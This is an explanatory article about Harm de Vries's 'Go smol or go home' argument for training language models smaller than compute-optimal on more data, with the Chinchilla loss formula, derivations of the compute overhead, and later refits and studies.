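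BigCode had already scanned for malware, removed 59,442 suspect files and begun checking licences file by file instead of only by repository. These precautions wouldn't reliably catch a file that someone had copied from a restrictively licensed project. But Jahanshahi and Mockus could do their study only because BigCode had published identifiers for every file. Outsiders can't check the data behind CodeLlama or DeepSeekCoder in this way, because their developers didn't disclose it.

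Members of BigCode's core team discussed the project with the European Parliament's Innovation Lab in early 2023, but de Vries himself has made no known public statement on wider AI risk or regulation.

In June 2024 BigCode released BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks that test whether models can use many software libraries. De Vries and von Werra were among its authors. ServiceNow built three models from the StarCoder family into its products. StarCoder2's published results compare it only with models from early 2024 or before, so they don't show how it compares with the open code models of 2026.

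## What did he argue in “Go smol or go home”?

In *Go smol or go home*, an April 2023 blog post, de Vries argued that most developers should train a model smaller than the compute-optimal one, which reaches the lowest error for a fixed training budget, and train it for longer. Training then takes more computing, but the finished model is faster and cheaper to run, and people with only a few graphics processors (GPUs) can use it. Many developers already did this, and de Vries wanted to show them how to calculate the extra computing required.

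The analysis grew out of discussions in BigCode's training group. De Vries noted that the original scaling-laws paper, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, had a similar graph.

### The Chinchilla formula

De Vries started from a DeepMind study of how to divide a training budget between a model's size and its data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that a model twice as large should be trained on twice as many tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times its size and took the same amount of computing to train.

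Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty of −ln p per predicted token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training. The published estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

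Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computing is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to cut the data by about 1%. The size term then shrinks by about α% of itself, and the data term grows by about β% of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

### Trading size for data

De Vries started from a compute-optimal model and multiplied its size by some fraction k_N. He then looked for the number k_D by which the developer must multiply the data to get the same loss. The two losses are equal when

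A/(k_N·N)^α + B/(k_D·D)^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

At the compute-optimal point the size term is β/α times the data term. Dividing the whole equation by B/D^β therefore leaves

(β/α)·k_N^−α + k_D^−β = β/α + 1

which rearranges to

k_D = (1 − (β/α)(k_N^−α − 1))^(−1/β)

The amount of computing grows by a factor of k_N·k_D. The trade-off doesn't depend on N, D or C, so it is the same for a university laboratory as for a company with a thousand times the budget.

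For a model half the compute-optimal size, the published exponents give 0.5^−0.34, or 1.266. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 0.28/0.34 gives 0.219. The number of training tokens must therefore grow by a factor k_D of (1 − 0.219)^(−1/0.28), or about 2.4, to reach the same loss. Training half the parameters on 2.4 times the tokens requires about 1.2 times the compute, an overhead of 20%.

Whether the smaller model saves compute overall depends on how much people use it. De Vries wrote that a developer who never runs the model should choose the compute-optimal size, and that one who runs it endlessly should choose the smallest model possible. He did not quantify the savings, but they can be estimated. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so halving N saves N operations on every token that users process. The extra training takes about 0.2 × 6ND, or 1.2ND, operations.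 The smaller model therefore uses less compute in total once users have processed more than about 1.2 times as many tokens as the compute-optimal model would have trained on.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) did this calculation in full, looking for the model size that reaches a given loss with the least total computing for training and use. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead reduces the total computing by 17%. If the model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the compute-optimal size is still about right.

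### The critical model size

The compute overhead rises slowly at first as the model shrinks, and then steeply. De Vries calculated an overhead of 2.8% for a model 75% of the compute-optimal size, about 100% for one at 30%, and 188% for one at 25%. He called the point around 30% the "critical model size", below which it becomes nearly impossible to reach the same loss, though he described it as a region of diminishing returns and not a hard threshold. More cautious developers could choose 40–60% of the compute-optimal size, which would take 10–42% more compute.

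The formula's hard limit is lower than 30%. With the published exponents, k_D becomes infinite at about 10% of the compute-optimal size, because the loss from the smaller model's limited size alone then equals the larger model's loss from limited size and limited data combined. The 30% figure is de Vries's judgement of where the extra compute stops being reasonable.

He then placed two existing models on the curve. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in February 2023, had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. For the same amount of compute, the formula's optimum is 12.5 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. De Vries found that LLaMA-7B roughly matched a model scaled down to 57% of that optimal size, with a compute overhead of about 12%. BigCode's own SantaCoder was harder to match, and the nearest fit was 46% of its optimal size, which works out to an overhead of about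 28%. He concluded that both models could have been even smaller and trained for longer.

He also gave developers a table of model sizes to aim for. At one compute budget, the optimal model has 9.9 billion parameters and is trained on 416 billion tokens. A 5-billion-parameter model would need 1 trillion tokens to match it, and a 3-billion-parameter model 2.8 trillion. The smallest StarCoder2 model, released the following year, is close to the 3-billion entry.

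### How well the numbers hold up

De Vries acknowledged several weaknesses in his argument. Small changes in the formula's exponents have a large effect on the result, and Hoffmann and colleagues had not fitted the formula to small models with very long training. The right values also depend on the dataset. Two models with the same loss might not have the same abilities, and training a small model efficiently across a large cluster may be harder.

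The exponents turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and the paper had also rounded the exponents too much. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, but their formula implied an optimum of about 70. The new formula, with α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, implies about 20.

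With these exponents, a half-size model needs 2.52 times the data and 26% more computing. The blog Educating Silicon recalculated the rest of de Vries's curve:

| Share of compute-optimal size | Extra computing, de Vries | Extra computing, after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 42% | 59% |
| 30% | about 100% | 166% |
| 25% | 188% | 362% |

His advice for moderate reductions in model size still holds under the refit, but the extra compute starts to rise steeply at smaller reductions than he estimated. LLaMA-7B comes out at about 44% of the size of the compute-optimal model with the same loss, for about 40% more compute, so it had less room to shrink than he thought.

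*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that DeepMind's advice on the compute-optimal point held under various changes to the analysis. This supports the starting point of de Vries's curve but provides little evidence about its far end.

The best evidence on very long training comes from Sardana and colleagues, who trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. The loss kept falling as they added data, and they reported no evidence for de Vries's critical model size. This is weaker evidence against him than it sounds, because they looked for a point where extra data stops helping. In the formula he used, extra data always helps, but by less and less as the loss approaches a floor set by the model's size. A direct test would compare a model well below 30%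 of the compute-optimal size with the compute-optimal one, to see whether the smaller model can match it.

Two of their other findings bear on the limits he had named. When they fitted the formula only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much more data would help in longer runs, so small models probably need more compute to train than de Vries calculated. The finding on abilities was more favorable to his argument, since their models' average score on a broad set of tests followed the loss closely.

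More recent work also suggests that the overhead is higher. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) mainly tested a new model design but also trained ordinary models on up to 1,600 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. A formula that adds the size and data terms, as Chinchilla's does, had about three times the error of one in which the larger term dominates. Repeating de Vries's derivation with the second formula and their coefficients gives 2.75 times the data and 38% more computing for a half-size model. They fitted that formula to models with at most 271 million parameters, so it may not hold for models with several billion.

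Another objection is that compressing a large model may work better than training a small one. An online commenter raised it in response to *Large language models aren't trained enough*, a similar post by a former DeepMind employee, rather than to de Vries's post. Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, deleting the parameters that matter least, or training a small model to imitate it. The commenter imagined a compute-optimal model whose loss starts 10% lower than the small model's and rises only 1 or 2% when compressed.

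Those figures were only an illustration, and they don't fit de Vries's case because he compared models with the same loss. Developers can also compress small models, but his calculation leaves out compression, so it can't show which approach gives the best model for a particular GPU.

### Small models since 2023

The practice de Vries recommended predated his post. Sardana and colleagues point out that LLaMA's developers had already cited the lower cost of running small models as a reason for their design, and de Vries used LLaMA-7B as an example in his post. That model was trained on about 145 tokens per parameter, seven times Chinchilla's ratio.

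Developers have since pushed the ratio of training tokens to parameters much higher. Llama 2-7B had 286 tokens per parameter in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, and Llama 3-8B had 1,875 in 2024, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That survey describes such overtraining as a deliberate way to get a model that is cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download.

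Huang and colleagues collected parameter and training-token counts for 257 models whose developers had published both. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. These medians exclude models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

A ratio of 1,040 is 52 times Chinchilla's. Under the refitted formula, a model with that ratio is a little over a quarter of the compute-optimal size and takes three to four times as much computing to train as the compute-optimal model. The typical small model is therefore already slightly below de Vries's critical size. This estimate is rough, because it applies the formula far outside the range of the data used to fit it and assumes every token is new. Developers often train on their best data several times, and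 each repeat helps less than the last.

New ways of using models have strengthened the case for small ones. Developers now often have a model try a problem many times, which multiplies the computation required. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same computing budget for answering, so a model a tenth the size got ten times as many attempts. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

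On eight sets of simple tasks, the best choice was a model much smaller and trained for much longer than the Chinchilla formula recommends. This held after fine-tuning, although the heavily trained models were harder to fine-tune. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the scoring assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. That is easier in programming, where automatic tests can check each attempt, than in most other work.
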